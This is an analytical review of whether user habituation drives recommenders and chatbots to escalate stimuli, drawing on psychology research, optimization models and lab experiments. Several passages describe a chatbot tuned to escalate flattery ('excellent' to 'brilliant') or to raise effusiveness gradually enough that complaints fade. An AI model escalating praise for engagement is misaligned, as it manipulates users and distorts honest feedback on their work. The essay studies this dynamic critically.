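# Novelty-chasing and stimulus escalation when users habituate

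## Habituation and the argument that it drives escalation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a stimulus after repeated exposure to it. For example, someone who starts using a chatbot at work might feel a small lift in the first week when it calls a draft "excellent" or a question "sharp". By the fourth week, the chatbot still gives the same compliments just as often, but the person barely notices them. If the company behind the chatbot keeps adjusting it so that users stay pleased or keep coming back, the adjustments may favour whatever restores the old reaction, perhaps a new running joke or a step up from "excellent" to "brilliant".

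This worry predates chatbots. In The New York Times' *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* (2018), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci compared YouTube's recommender, the software that picks which videos to offer next, to a restaurant that keeps serving its customers sugary, fatty food. "Over time, our tastes adjust," Tufekci wrote, and the customers want more sugar and more fat, which the restaurant supplies. The comparison rests on an idea that psychologists have called the hedonic treadmill since 1971, which is that satisfactions fade into indifference, so a person has to keep finding new ones to stay equally happy. Tufekci's comparison adds a business that gains whenever its customers want more.

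The argument contains several separate claims about people, systems and what causes what, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### What fades, and how to tell

*Habituation to pain*, a review of pain research, quotes the standard 2009 definition of habituation as "a behavioral response decrement that results from repeated stimulation" and that isn't caused by tired senses or muscles. By this definition, a user who skims past a compliment at midnight because their eyes are sore is fatigued, not habituated. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (Lloyd, Medina and colleagues, 2014) lists ten behavioural marks of habituation, two of which help distinguish it from fatigue. Habituation is fairly specific to the stimulus, so a person who has stopped reacting to one stimulus still reacts to a different one, whereas a tired person reacts weakly to both. An unrelated surprise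 can also revive the response to the old stimulus for a while, an effect called dishabituation. Recovery after a break is on the list too, but rest also cures tiredness, so recovery alone is weak evidence of habituation.

Lloyd and colleagues use the same tests to distinguish habituation from a full stomach, though this distinction hardly matters for praise. They hypothesise that rewards that meet no bodily need, including smiles and praise, lose their effect faster than food or water. If they are right, compliments from a chatbot are a problem because they are easy to repeat and quickly lose their effect.

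Galak and Redden (2018), in *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic Decline*, use "hedonic decline" more narrowly than habituation, to mean the fall in enjoyment that typically comes with repeated exposure. Some of the literature calls this "satiation". A user may stop typing "thank you" in reply to compliments while enjoying them as much as before, which would be habituation without hedonic decline. Repetition can also increase enjoyment. Listeners often come to like an unfamiliar song after hearing it several times, and psychologists call the general tendency to like what has become familiar the mere-exposure effect. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, treat mere exposure and hedonic adaptation as separate effects that a model of a recommender's users might need to include. People could come to like a chatbot's odd manner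 in the same way, so researchers should measure whether enjoyment declines in each case rather than assume it does.

People also experience each new stimulus relative to the intensity they have come to expect, called the adaptation level. Formal models usually treat this level as a weighted average of past intensities, with recent ones counting most. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, distinguish a shift in this level from desensitization, a general dulling of the response. In their example, a prisoner in a seven-foot cell is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly better. After the adaptation level shifts, the prisoner feels neutral about the seven-foot cell and cares a good deal about the extra two feet. A desensitized prisoner would also have stopped suffering, but would not care about the extra space.

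The escalation argument depends on how a chatbot user has adapted to praise, although the user would report the same fading of pleasure either way. If the user's adaptation level has risen to "excellent", then "brilliant" still stands out, and a small step up produces a fresh reaction. If the user has become jaded about compliments altogether, the same step produces very little reaction, which would not encourage a system to escalate further.

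A drop in ratings doesn't always mean a drop in enjoyment. Someone who scores a chatbot at 80 out of 100 in the first week and 60 in the fourth may be enjoying it less, or may be enjoying it just as much but have since met a better chatbot and decided to keep 80 for that one. Frederick and Loewenstein call the second case scale norming. People decide for themselves what the ends of a scale mean, and experience can change those meanings without changing how they feel. A second measure, such as facial expression or how long the user lingers over a compliment, helps but isn't conclusive, because people can also change their standards for how to behave.

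It also matters which response the system is measuring. Psychologists separate liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. *Liking, wanting, and the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction* (2016) assigns the two to different brain circuits and describes drug addiction as wanting that can grow even when liking does not. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, also treats wanting a reward as separable from enjoying it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, apply the distinction to people's relationships with chatbots, where a user might go on wanting conversations they enjoy less and less.

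This is a problem for the simple version of the argument. A company that counts return visits is measuring something closer to wanting than to liking. If users keep wanting the content while liking it less, return visits don't drop, and the system gets no signal to change what it serves. Users could then habituate in the ordinary sense without any escalation.

### The argument in three links

Stated carefully, the argument makes three claims:

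1. The same person's response to a fixed stimulus falls with repetition.
2. The system then gives that person newer or stronger stimuli.
3. The fall in response causes the change in what the system gives.

The first claim specifies a "fixed" stimulus because a person's responses to a changing one are hard to interpret. Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate this with electric shocks. If an experimenter raises the current over a series of trials and the subject yells louder each time, the subject may have adapted (and yelled less than they otherwise would have), become more sensitive (and yelled more), or not changed at all. The same problem arises with a deployed chatbot or recommender because its output keeps changing. A user whose enjoyment stays level while the flattery increases may be habituating steadily, or may not care about flattery. To find out, someone has to present the old stimulus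 again, unchanged, and measure the user's response.

Most popular statements of the worry establish that intensity rises but not why. They also disagree on the order of events. In the restaurant analogy, the diners' tastes adjust and the stronger food follows. In Psychiatric Times (2026), repeated recommendation of similar clips drives both the escalation and the viewer's gradual desensitization, so the dulled response could be a by-product of escalation that would have happened anyway. The direct way to test whether habituation drives escalation is to interrupt it by giving some users breaks long enough for their response to recover, while keeping the system's other inputs as similar as possible. If the system escalates just as fast for the rested users, habituation is not the cause.

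When a user's response fades, a system can chase novelty by switching to a different stimulus, as when a chatbot stops giving compliments and starts telling jokes, or a recommender moves from cookery to sailing. It can also escalate by intensifying the same kind of stimulus, going from "excellent" to "brilliant", or from a heated argument to a screaming one. Ditum (2019), in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*, describes an algorithm called Reinforce that was built for something like novelty-chasing. It was meant to widen users' tastes so that they would spend longer on YouTube, and one Google researcher spoke of leading users "towards a different state" instead of recommending familiar content. Such a system would unsettle some people, but it has no built-in tendency to make anything more extreme. Most critics are concerned about the harm from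 escalation.

Whether an optimizer settles on novelty or escalation should depend on the drawbacks of each. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, points out that variety means trading down, since a person bored with a favourite restaurant has to go to one that is generally less good. A system that has used up a user's favourite subjects faces the same problem, and a stronger version of those subjects may then seem the better option. Redden also notes that people usually recover from satiation if left alone for a time. Leaving the user alone would therefore be a third option, and often the best one for the user, but a system rewarded for daily engagement loses reward on every day of the break.

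The optimizer is whatever adjusts the stimuli to raise a measured reward. It may be a training process that alters a language model to win better ratings, a video creator who studies view counts, or a product team that tries two versions of a chatbot and ships the one with better retention (the share of users who are still active after a given time). All of these can work without any notion of habituation. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that can vary its content along a single dimension, as if with one dial. When the platform turns the dial up, engagement rises. This leaves users better off in one of the paper's examples and worse off in another, but the platform can't tell which from the rise in engagement. Nor can it tell from that rise whether users had grown used to the earlier setting.

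Escalation can also happen on two timescales. In within-user escalation, a system raises the intensity for one person over repeated use. Habituation can drive this only if the system can respond to that person's changing reactions, for example through a profile or a memory of past conversations. Much chatbot training doesn't track users this way. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated interactions, and that people then use the models over long periods. Training on isolated conversations alone cannot connect a user's fourth week with their first, so it has no direct way to teach a model to praise someone more strongly as the effect wears off.

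A chatbot with a constant tone could still contribute to escalation between releases, where each new version is more intense than the last because users had adapted to the last. For example, a company might test a successor to its chatbot on people who have used the old one for a year. The old level of warmth now seems flat to them, so they prefer the warmer candidate and the company ships it. A year later the same thing happens again. Because each version's tone stays constant while it is on the market, a search for rising intensity within single accounts would find nothing. Comparing old and new users might reveal the process. If adaptation explains the preference for the warmer candidate, long-standing users should favour it more strongly than newcomers do. If newcomers favour it just as much, the old version was probably too cool for people's taste from the start.

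### Other reasons why intensity might rise

At least four other things can produce a rising curve. Any of them can operate alongside habituation, so finding one does not rule out habituation as a contributing cause.

A recommender that is still learning what someone likes can, for a while, look much like one that is chasing a habituating user. It starts with a mild guess, tries something stronger, gets a better response and moves up. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) models a case like this, in which a recommender has been supplying too little of some category, a short burst of exposure prompts users to respond, and their responses become training signals that can change what the recommender shows later. The users' tastes need not have changed at all. The best evidence for distinguishing the two cases is how users respond to the earlier, milder material.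 It will appeal to a user with a fixed taste as much as ever, whereas for a habituating user it will have lost some of its appeal and should regain part of it after a few weeks away. With a fixed taste, the escalation also stops once the system finds the right level, but this is weaker evidence because a system chasing a habituating user will also level off when it runs out of stronger material.

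The managers in Tufekci's restaurant analogy say they are "merely serving us what we want". Munger defends a version of this argument in *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, which describes the algorithm as an efficient way of matching supply to demand. Munger says "the demand is already there" and that creators have some part in shaping it. Usage records can help show whether the user or the system is leading the escalation. The user is leading if stronger material appears mainly after they search or ask for it, and the system is leading if it appears unprompted. A better test would hold the system's offerings fixed and see whether the user still moves to stronger material. It is harder to assign the lead when the user asks for stronger material because the milder kind no longer has the same effect. Habituation would then be causing the escalation,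 and the system would only be meeting requests.

The average intensity of conversations with a chatbot can rise even if no individual user changes. Suppose that casual users drift away from a companion chatbot after a month and devoted users stay. The average conversation will be more intense in the sixth month than in the first, and if the product team tunes the chatbot to its current users, conversations will become more intense still, even though nobody has habituated. Frederick and Loewenstein raise the same problem about joggers and pain: jogging may teach people to bear discomfort, or people who bear discomfort well may take up jogging. To avoid this problem, researchers need to follow the same people from the beginning and keep track of those who leave. Departures can also hide real habituation. If the users who got bored are the ones who left, enjoyment will look steadier among those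 who remain than it was across the original group.

The last possibility applies mostly to chatbots. A language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A warm reply makes a warmer one more likely, and the user responds in kind, so both can become effusive over a long conversation. Recommenders also have a feedback loop, which Facebook (2021) calls preference amplification: the more a system shows people items they already like, the more strongly it reinforces those preferences. The response to a favoured kind of item therefore strengthens with repetition, whereas habituation would weaken it. The simplest check for a chatbot is to start a new conversation with its memory cleared. If the earlier text was driving the escalation, the tone should return to where it began, but a habituated user's response would still be dulled. A researcher can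 also replace the user with a script that sends the same lukewarm messages every time. A script cannot get used to praise, so if the praise still increases, the cause is the model and its own earlier replies.

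## Mathematical models of an optimizer serving a habituating user

We can check part of the escalation argument by logic alone. If we assume that people habituate according to a definite rule, we can give an optimizer a goal and calculate what it would do. The calculation can show whether escalation follows from habituation alone or also requires some condition that popular versions of the argument leave out. Laboratory experiments are needed to show whether anyone's enjoyment actually follows the assumed rule.

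### Switching between items

Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, study a recommender that has a fixed catalogue and must show one item at every step. The word "bandit" comes from slot machines. It refers to a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly among options and learns what each one pays only by trying it. In the classic version an option pays no less for having just been chosen. In a rebounding bandit, every item has a satiation level s that goes up when the recommender shows the item and fades when it doesn't:

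s(t) = γ(s(t−1) + u(t−1))

Here u(t−1) is 1 if the recommender showed the item at the previous step and 0 if it did not, and γ is the share of satiation that survives from one step to the next. Showing the item at step t earns b − λs(t), where b is what the item pays when fresh and λ is how much each unit of satiation takes away. (The full model also adds random noise to the satiation level.)

With b = 3, λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a recommender that repeats one song receives rewards of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, and the reward keeps falling towards 2. If it alternates between two equally good songs, it receives 3, 3, 2.75 and 2.75, and the reward levels off near 2.67. With five such songs in rotation, the limit is about 2.97, so a small catalogue removes almost all of the loss from habituation.

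Liu and colleagues prove that rotating through the items is optimal when all items share the same b, λ and γ and satiation has no random component. Under these conditions, a greedy recommender, which always picks the item with the highest immediate reward, cycles through the catalogue in a fixed order, and no other policy yields a higher total reward over any number of steps. A recommender can therefore achieve the best result by rotating the items, without estimating how fast users tire of them or modelling satiation at all.

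Greedy recommendation fails when the user has a favourite song. Suppose the favourite yields 3 when fresh and the second-best song yields 2.125, with the other numbers as before. The greedy recommender plays the favourite for 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and at the fourth step both songs yield 2.125, for a total of 9.875. A recommender that plays the second-best song at the third step gets 2.125 instead of 2.25, but the favourite recovers to 2.625 by the fourth step, and the total is 10.25. This is a small case of a general example in the paper. The greedy recommender plays the favourite until it yields no more than the alternative. A recommender that plans ahead switches while the favourite is still the better song, so that the favourite can recover.

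Planning ahead takes a lot of computation, because the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of steps. In one test with five items and 30 steps, Liu and colleagues needed 1,610 seconds to find the exact best sequence. Planning up to 15 steps at a time took less than two seconds and produced about as much reward. A system that doesn't already know how quickly repetition reduces each item's reward has to learn this too. Liu and colleagues' algorithm shows each item many times in a row and records how far the reward falls, which bores the user.

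This model does not produce escalation. Even if we gave more intense items a higher b, a greedy recommender would start with the most intense item and bring in milder ones as the user habituated to the stronger ones. Tufekci's restaurant serves them in the reverse order.

The result depends on the assumption that tiring of one item doesn't change a person's appetite for any other. Liu and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic, since a diner who is sick of one pizzeria will probably avoid the pizzeria down the road as well. If boredom with one heated political argument spreads to all of them, the system gains very little by switching to another. It would have to change the subject or show more intense arguments.

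### Raising the intensity

To study escalation, a model needs a dial for strength. The one below is a deliberately simple illustration that comes from no published paper, although its rule for the adaptation level is the standard weighted average. In each session t, the system delivers a stimulus of intensity x(t), such as praise of a certain strength. The user feels only the difference between this and their adaptation level a(t), which then moves part of the way towards what they have just received:

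r(t) = x(t) − a(t)

a(t+1) = a(t) + α(x(t) − a(t))

A new user starts with an adaptation level of a = 0. With α = 0.5, that level closes half its gap to the stimulus intensity after each session. If the intensity stays at 10, the user's felt response r is 10 in the first session, then 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

Intensity also costs the system something, or it would simply go to the maximum at once. Let the cost be c·x²/2, with c = 0.1. This could stand for the expense of making more spectacular videos, or for the complaints that a chatbot attracts when it gushes. The optimizer's payoff in each session is the felt response minus the cost. What it then does depends on its goal:

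| Optimizer's goal | Intensity, sessions 1 to 4 | Felt response |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: the best payoff in the current session | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| The best total over four sessions, after which everything ends | 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10 | 1.25, 1.9, 3.4, 6.7 |
| The best total with no end, each later session counting for 0.9 of the one before | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 1.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 |
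| Keep the felt response at 10, or the user leaves | 10, 15, 20, 25 | 10, 10, 10, 10 |

The greedy optimizer takes the adaptation level as given, because past sessions have already fixed it. One more unit of intensity adds 1 to the felt response, whatever the adaptation level, and adds 0.1x to the cost. These balance at x = 10 in every session. The optimizer therefore keeps the intensity the same as the user habituates, since raising it would gain no more than it would have at the start. By the fourth session, the felt response has fallen to 1.25, while the cost is still 5.

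An optimizer that plans for four sessions also accounts for how intensity lowers later responses. A unit of intensity in the first session adds 1 to the response there but lowers the next three responses by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the net gain is only 0.125. The net gain is 0.25 in the second session, 0.5 in the third, and 1 in the last, because no session follows it. Setting each of these equal to 0.1x gives intensities of 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10. In general, for T sessions, x(t) = (1−α)^(T−t)/c. The plan scores 6.6 in total, whereas the greedy optimizer scores −1.25. Intensity rises because the optimizer holds back early to avoid raising the user's expectations and holds back less as the end approaches, not because it is reacting to a faded response.

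Without an end date, the optimizer never reaches a point where it should stop limiting intensity. If a payoff one session later counts for 0.9 of a payoff now, each unit of intensity reduces later payoffs by 0.45 + 0.2025 + …, or about 0.82 in total. The net gain per unit is therefore about 0.18 in every session, and the best intensity is a constant 1.8. For a discount factor β, the formula is x = (1−β)/(c(1−β(1−α))), which gives an intensity of 6.7 when β = 0.5 and 0.2 when β = 0.99. This optimizer chooses a lower intensity the more weight it gives to future payoffs, which goes against the common assumption that a system built for long-term engagement has the most reason to escalate.

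The fourth optimizer loses the user if the felt response drops below 10, and it uses the weakest stimulus that prevents this. The intensity must therefore exceed the user's adaptation level by 10. As that level goes from 0 to 5, 10 and 15, the intensity goes from 10 to 15, 20 and 25. This is the escalation that critics describe, and it continues at 5 per session until the system reaches its strongest available stimulus. If that is 50, the system reaches it in the ninth session and loses the user in the tenth. Intensity rises more slowly for a less demanding user. Someone who needs a felt response of only 1 requires intensities of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

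The costs in this fourth case are 5, 11.25, 20 and 31.25, so they exceed the felt response of 10 in every session after the first. The optimizer's objective must therefore also reward keeping the user, for example through a subscription fee or a target for daily active users. Otherwise, the optimal policy is to let the user leave.

The user habituates in all four cases, but the intensity rises in only two. In this model, escalation requires either a known end or a threshold below which the user leaves.

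That conclusion assumes a linear response, in which the tenth unit above expectation feels as good as the first. Suppose instead that each extra unit adds less, and the felt response is the natural logarithm of 1 + x − a. A greedy optimizer then chooses 2.7, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.4, and continues towards 10, with the climb slowing until it stops. As the adaptation level rises, a given intensity exceeds expectation by less, which puts the user on the steep part of the curve, where a small increase in intensity raises the felt response a lot. Habituation therefore makes this optimizer escalate even without an end date or a threshold. An optimizer with a discount factor of 0.9 also climbs at first, but it levels off near 1.8.

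Desensitization has the opposite effect. If repetition dulls the response to everything, so that a unit of intensity produces a response of 1 in the first session, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third, a greedy optimizer cuts the intensity from 10 to 5 to 2.5, because the added response from a stronger stimulus no longer outweighs its drawbacks. Whether a system raises or lowers intensity can therefore depend on whether the user's adaptation level has risen or their response has dulled.

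### Experiences with a known end

Researchers in service operations have studied the known-end case in more detail, because concerts, guided tours and spa treatments all finish at a set time. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, ask how a provider should order activities so that customers are most satisfied when they look back. In their model, customers have an adaptation level, which the paper calls acclimation, and they forget, so recent moments count for more. They find that short experiences should build in a crescendo, while long ones should follow a U shape, starting high, dipping in the middle and finishing at the peak.

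A small calculation helps to explain the U shape. Suppose there are five activities of equal length, with service levels of 1 to 5 and a linear response. The adaptation level closes 90% of the gap at each step, and the weight of a memory halves with each step. One unit of service in each of the five slots then changes the final judgement by about −0.08, −0.15, −0.29, −0.40 and 1, including the disappointment it causes later. Only the last slot helps, because a good activity in any earlier slot raises expectations for something that the customer will remember better. The harm is greatest just before the end. The best activity therefore goes last and the second-best goes first, where it does the least damage, which gives the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. If customers forgot nothing, all five effects would be positive and rising, and the best order would be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

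The dip arises because the provider has to include every activity in the sequence. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services* (Roels, 2019) models a provider that can instead choose the levels freely within a total budget. Its customers adapt and forget but don't satiate, and each added unit increases their enjoyment by less. The provider should then set each activity further above the adaptation level than the one before. For a common family of response curves, the levels themselves rise too. *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, a UCLA dissertation, also finds that a provider able to set each level within a range should set higher levels for later activities. These results are the closest in the service literature to the second row of the table.

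The same adaptation rule can produce a rise to a final peak or other shapes, depending on what people remember. In *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, Li, Dai and Qi (2021) start by observing that performers often put their biggest moment in the middle. At the 1993 Super Bowl, for example, Michael Jackson sang "Billie Jean" second out of five songs. They show that a peak in the middle can't be best if people forget everything at the same rate, but it can be if the peak is more memorable than the rest. The best order then has a low point directly before or after the peak, for contrast.

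Novelty and intensity can also rise together. Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, combine an adaptation level, which is the amount a person is used to consuming, with a satiation level, which builds up when they consume more than that and then fades. The best consumption plan rises over time if there is only adaptation, but if there is only satiation, it is high at the beginning and end and smooth in between. When a person chooses between two goods and how much of each to consume, the best plan alternates between the goods while the amounts increase. A chatbot that followed such a plan would alternate between jokes and compliments and make both stronger over time.

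Baucells and Sarin also find that adaptation can protect people against satiation. In their model, only consumption above the accustomed level is satiating, so someone used to classical music can listen to it all day, while a newcomer soon has enough. Similarly, a long-time chatbot user might tolerate an amount of praise that would drive a new user away.

In Baucells and Sarin's model, people plan their own consumption, and in the service models, the provider tries to please the customer. Rising intensity can therefore be best for the person, as at a well-planned concert, so a rise alone is not evidence of exploitation. These models also assume that people stay. Roels states that customers are captive throughout the encounter and that the provider controls the order of events. A chatbot user can close the window at any time, and there is usually no agreed last session.

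A measurement window could have the same effect as an end date. If a product team is judged on four-session trials and nothing after each trial counts, its best plan in the straight-line model is 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10 in the first trial and the same in the second. The stimulus then falls from 10 to 1.25 between trials, and the user feels the drop sharply. A known end therefore produces a sawtooth pattern in the records, whereas a threshold for leaving produces a climb that continues from one trial into the next.

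### Fixed baselines and growing appetites

In all of these models, the adaptation level follows whatever the system supplies. Curmei and colleagues represent a user's tastes as a point in a space of content features, and the user's rating of an item depends on how well the item lines up with those tastes. They use "hedonic adaptation" differently, to mean that the tastes move a fixed fraction of the way back towards a personal baseline at every step, no matter what the recommender shows. If the fraction is one tenth, about half of any displacement is gone after seven steps. Someone who has never cared for sport and gets a burst of enthusiasm for it will lose that enthusiasm whether or not the recommender keeps showing sport.

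With this kind of adaptation, showing stronger content doesn't stop the drift. Strong content doesn't raise the baseline either, so the system has no rising expectations to exceed. Both versions fit the observation that pleasures fade, but only the version with a moving adaptation level gives the system a reason to show stronger content.

Curmei and colleagues' model of operant conditioning, the tendency to do more of what has been rewarding, comes closer to a moving adaptation level. The user compares each rating with a weighted average of past ratings, and tastes shift towards content that beats the average and away from content that falls short. When the researchers simulated a greedy recommender serving such a user, it found an item the user liked and kept showing it. The user's liking grew until expectations caught up, and then a small random disappointment turned the user against the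 item. The recommender kept serving it while interest fell almost to zero, and another kind of content caught on only later. The researchers found no report of such oscillations in the psychology they reviewed, and they suggest that the model may be at fault.

Curmei and colleagues also show, in simulation, that a recommender can do well on two common measures, engagement and diversity, while steering its users' preferences. Engagement here is the average rating, and diversity is how evenly consumption is spread over the catalogue. For users with fixed tastes, a softmax recommender, which picks items at random but favours those with high predicted ratings, achieves the best possible trade-off between the two. The simulated users instead come to like whatever they see. A recommender that offered them only items lying in the direction in which their tastes had just moved kept those tastes travelling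 around the space and beat the softmax recommender on both measures. On the company's charts, these users would appear happier and broader in their interests. The simulation relies on mere exposure and doesn't model habituation, but it implies that a high diversity score is not enough to show that a system which keeps supplying new things is serving its users well.

Some models assume that consuming one item makes the next more valuable, the opposite of habituation. In *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026) take this assumption from economists' work on addictive goods. They fit an equation in which a video's value depends on how long the user watches it, with diminishing returns, and on how much the user has already watched in the session. In two short-video datasets, one with 10,000 volunteers and the other with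 1,411 users, earlier viewing initially raised the value of the next video. Value peaked after an average of 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 in the second, then fell as fatigue set in.

If people are like this, a recommender doesn't need stronger material in the first few minutes of a session, because more of the same becomes more attractive on its own. But the evidence is weaker than the size of the datasets suggests. Xu and colleagues infer value from predicted clicks and the share of each video that the user watched, which are closer to wanting than to liking. Watching time is also both part of their measure of value and one of the variables they use to explain it, so some of the fit comes from how they set up the equation.

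### Spacing and breaks

Some models also cover Redden's third option, leaving the user alone for a while. The rebounding bandit can include it without changes to the model. Liu and colleagues mention that "no recommendation" can be treated as an item with a constant reward of zero. A greedy system would choose it once the reward of every other item had fallen below zero.

When the stimulus can't change, the optimizer can adjust only its timing. Darmasubramanian, Pareek and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Stick*, work out when to show a given number of identical adverts within a fixed period. Each earlier advert reduces the reward from the next, and the reduction shrinks as the gap between them grows. The best schedule spreads the adverts almost evenly if the irritation fades quickly. The more slowly it fades, the more adverts should go at the very beginning and the very end, because this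 maximizes the total time between pairs. The model doesn't include stronger adverts, which is the main reason the advertiser responds to habituation by adjusting the gaps.

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, argue that a platform can increase engagement by sometimes telling users to stop. They adapt the equations ecologists use for predators and prey, with the user's visits as the predator and the user's interest as the prey. Interest makes visits more frequent, visits deplete interest, and interest recovers when the user stays away. A platform that serves as much as it can will therefore deplete the user's interest too far. Visits drop only some time after interest has run low, so a platform that tracks only visits will detect the problem late.

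The best share of visits to answer with a break prompt is 1 − 2d/g, or zero if that is negative, where g is the strength with which recommendations build the habit of visiting and d is the rate at which the habit fades by itself. Breaks help only with users whose habit builds more than twice as fast as it fades. For a user with d/g = 0.25, the platform should answer half of all visits with a break prompt, which raises the long-run rate of visits by a third. Answering three quarters of visits with a break prompt would drive the user away completely.

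These gains are in visits, and a visit counts whether the user gets a video or a prompt to rest. The same equations imply that the user consumes less content. In the example, consumption falls by a third, from 0.75 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the most that the user's interest could sustain. A company that earns its money from subscriptions might welcome this trade-off, but one that sells an advert with every video would not, and it would still have an incentive to offer stronger content instead.

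Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from a public set of about a million film ratings. The breaks it suggested raised long-run engagement by about 6% over a policy with no breaks. A cruder rule, which called a break whenever consumption passed a certain limit, did almost as well when they picked the best limit in hindsight, but a slightly lower limit did harm. The simulated users followed a version of the same predator-prey rules, so the test shows that the method can find good break schedules if people behave this way, but not whether they do.

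Breaks can also limit escalation by the one optimizer in the table that otherwise escalates indefinitely. Suppose that the user who needs a felt response of 10 skips every other session, and that their adaptation level falls by half during each session they miss. The required intensity is then 10, 12.5, 13.75 and 14.4, and it never goes above 15. With two missed sessions between visits, it stays below 12. These limits hold even though the user needs the same felt response and adapts just as fast as before, but they depend on the user getting no similar stimulation during the break. If the user spends the break with another chatbot that praises them just as intensely, their adaptation level stays high and the required intensity continues to rise from where it left off.

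## Laboratory experiments on novelty, intensity and lost enjoyment

In 1999, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman played people a 45-second sample of a favourite song 15 times in quick succession and had them rate it along the way. *Is variety the spice of life?* (Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein, 2011) reports that people enjoyed the sample at first, but much less after the sixth play. Because the same people rated the same music throughout, this is a fair test of whether a person's response to a fixed stimulus falls with repetition. *Multi-Unit Consumption Structure and Its Influence on Hedonic Decline* (Kim, 2023) cites similar findings for art, videos and food. The first step in the escalation argument, that enjoyment falls with repetition, is therefore well supported, at least for short sessions and for people on average.

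### Why enjoyment falls, and for whom

In their review of hedonic decline, Galak and Redden group the causes into three classes: feedback from the body, changes in perception, and self-reflection. A full stomach is an example of feedback from the body. Perception changes when someone stops noticing the details of a picture they have seen many times. Self-reflection covers people's beliefs about their own consumption, such as how much of something they have already had.

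People's beliefs about how much they have consumed can affect their enjoyment even when the amount stays the same. Kim describes an experiment in which Redden and Galak showed people a pleasing photograph 20 times, leading some to think that 20 viewings was a lot and others that it was not many. Those who thought it was a lot lost more of their enjoyment.

A chatbot user who tires of praise has probably either stopped noticing it or decided they have had too much. Stronger praise might regain the attention of a user who has stopped noticing it. It would do little for a user who has concluded that the chatbot flatters everybody, and it could well confirm their suspicion.

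People also differ in how their enjoyment declines. Galak, Kim and Redden (2022), in *Identifying the temporal profiles of hedonic decline*, found that some people's enjoyment stays flat, some people's falls steadily, and some people's drops soon after the start. These patterns were fairly stable, so a person's pattern with one stimulus predicted their pattern with a new one, or with the same one later. A personality trait called need for cognition, roughly how much someone enjoys thinking, partly explained who showed which pattern. The patterns also affected whether and how soon people chose to repeat an experience.

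An average can hide these differences. If mean enjoyment falls from 80 to 60, everyone may have lost 20 points, or a third of the people may have lost 60 and the rest nothing. In the second case, a product team that responded to the average would add novelty or intensity for a majority who were still content. A system that adjusts to each person could instead use a few sessions to identify who tires quickly. If habituation drives escalation, the system would escalate most for those people.

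### Raising the intensity

In the best-known experiment on gradual increases in intensity, Davis and Wagner (1969) repeatedly exposed one group of rats to a 120-decibel tone, which is about as loud as a nearby siren and makes a rat jump. Another group heard tones that grew gradually louder. When the researchers then tested both groups at 120 decibels, the rats from the gradual series had habituated at least as much as the rats that had heard the 120-decibel tone throughout.

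Ponce, Quintana and colleagues (2011), in *Habituation of the eyeblink response in humans*, found a similar effect in people. Two groups, matched for how strongly they blinked at the start, each heard 110 short tones. One group heard every tone at 90 decibels, while the other heard tones that rose from 60 to 90 decibels in steps of 3. Over the last ten tones, when both groups were hearing 90 decibels, the gradual group responded significantly less, even though it had never heard that tone before and the constant group had already heard it 100 times.

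A simple adaptation-level model can't explain this result. After 100 tones at 90 decibels, a listener should expect 90 and notice no difference at the next tone. Someone who has just heard a run of tones at 87 should expect about 87, so the first tone at 90 should stand out a little. The model therefore predicts a slightly stronger response from the gradual group, but Ponce and colleagues observed a weaker one.

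Sensitization, the strengthening of a response with repetition, may explain the difference. According to the dual-process theory of habituation, a repeated stimulus can sensitize and habituate at the same time, and the visible response is the net result. Loud noises are especially sensitizing. A rat that hears 120 decibels from the start may stay on edge, which offsets some of its habituation. A rat that starts with quieter tones can habituate without becoming so aroused, and carry that habituation over to each slightly louder tone.

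However, the effect doesn't hold for every response. Kyriacou, Siddle and Spinks (1977), in *The incremental stimulus intensity effect and habituation of evoked electrodermal responses*, measured skin conductance, which rises as people sweat, in response to tones of constant, gradually rising or randomly ordered intensity. In their first experiment, 45 people heard eight tones, with the rising series going from 42 to 70 decibels, and the groups habituated equally. In the second, 36 people heard 25 tones, with the rising series going from 80 to 100 decibels. The constant tones produced significantly more habituation than the rising ones, in both the frequency and the size of responses. The second result is what the adaptation-level model would predict and what an escalating system would need.

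The evidence is mixed on whether gradual escalation would help a system designed to get strong reactions. The rat and eyeblink experiments suggest that small steps can take someone to a high intensity while their reaction keeps shrinking. But a weak reaction might also benefit the system. In the simple model of escalation, complaints about gushing counted against higher intensity. If the gushing increased slowly enough, users' annoyance might also fade through habituation, and they would complain less. The chatbot could then end up far more effusive than at the start without pleasing users any more than before.

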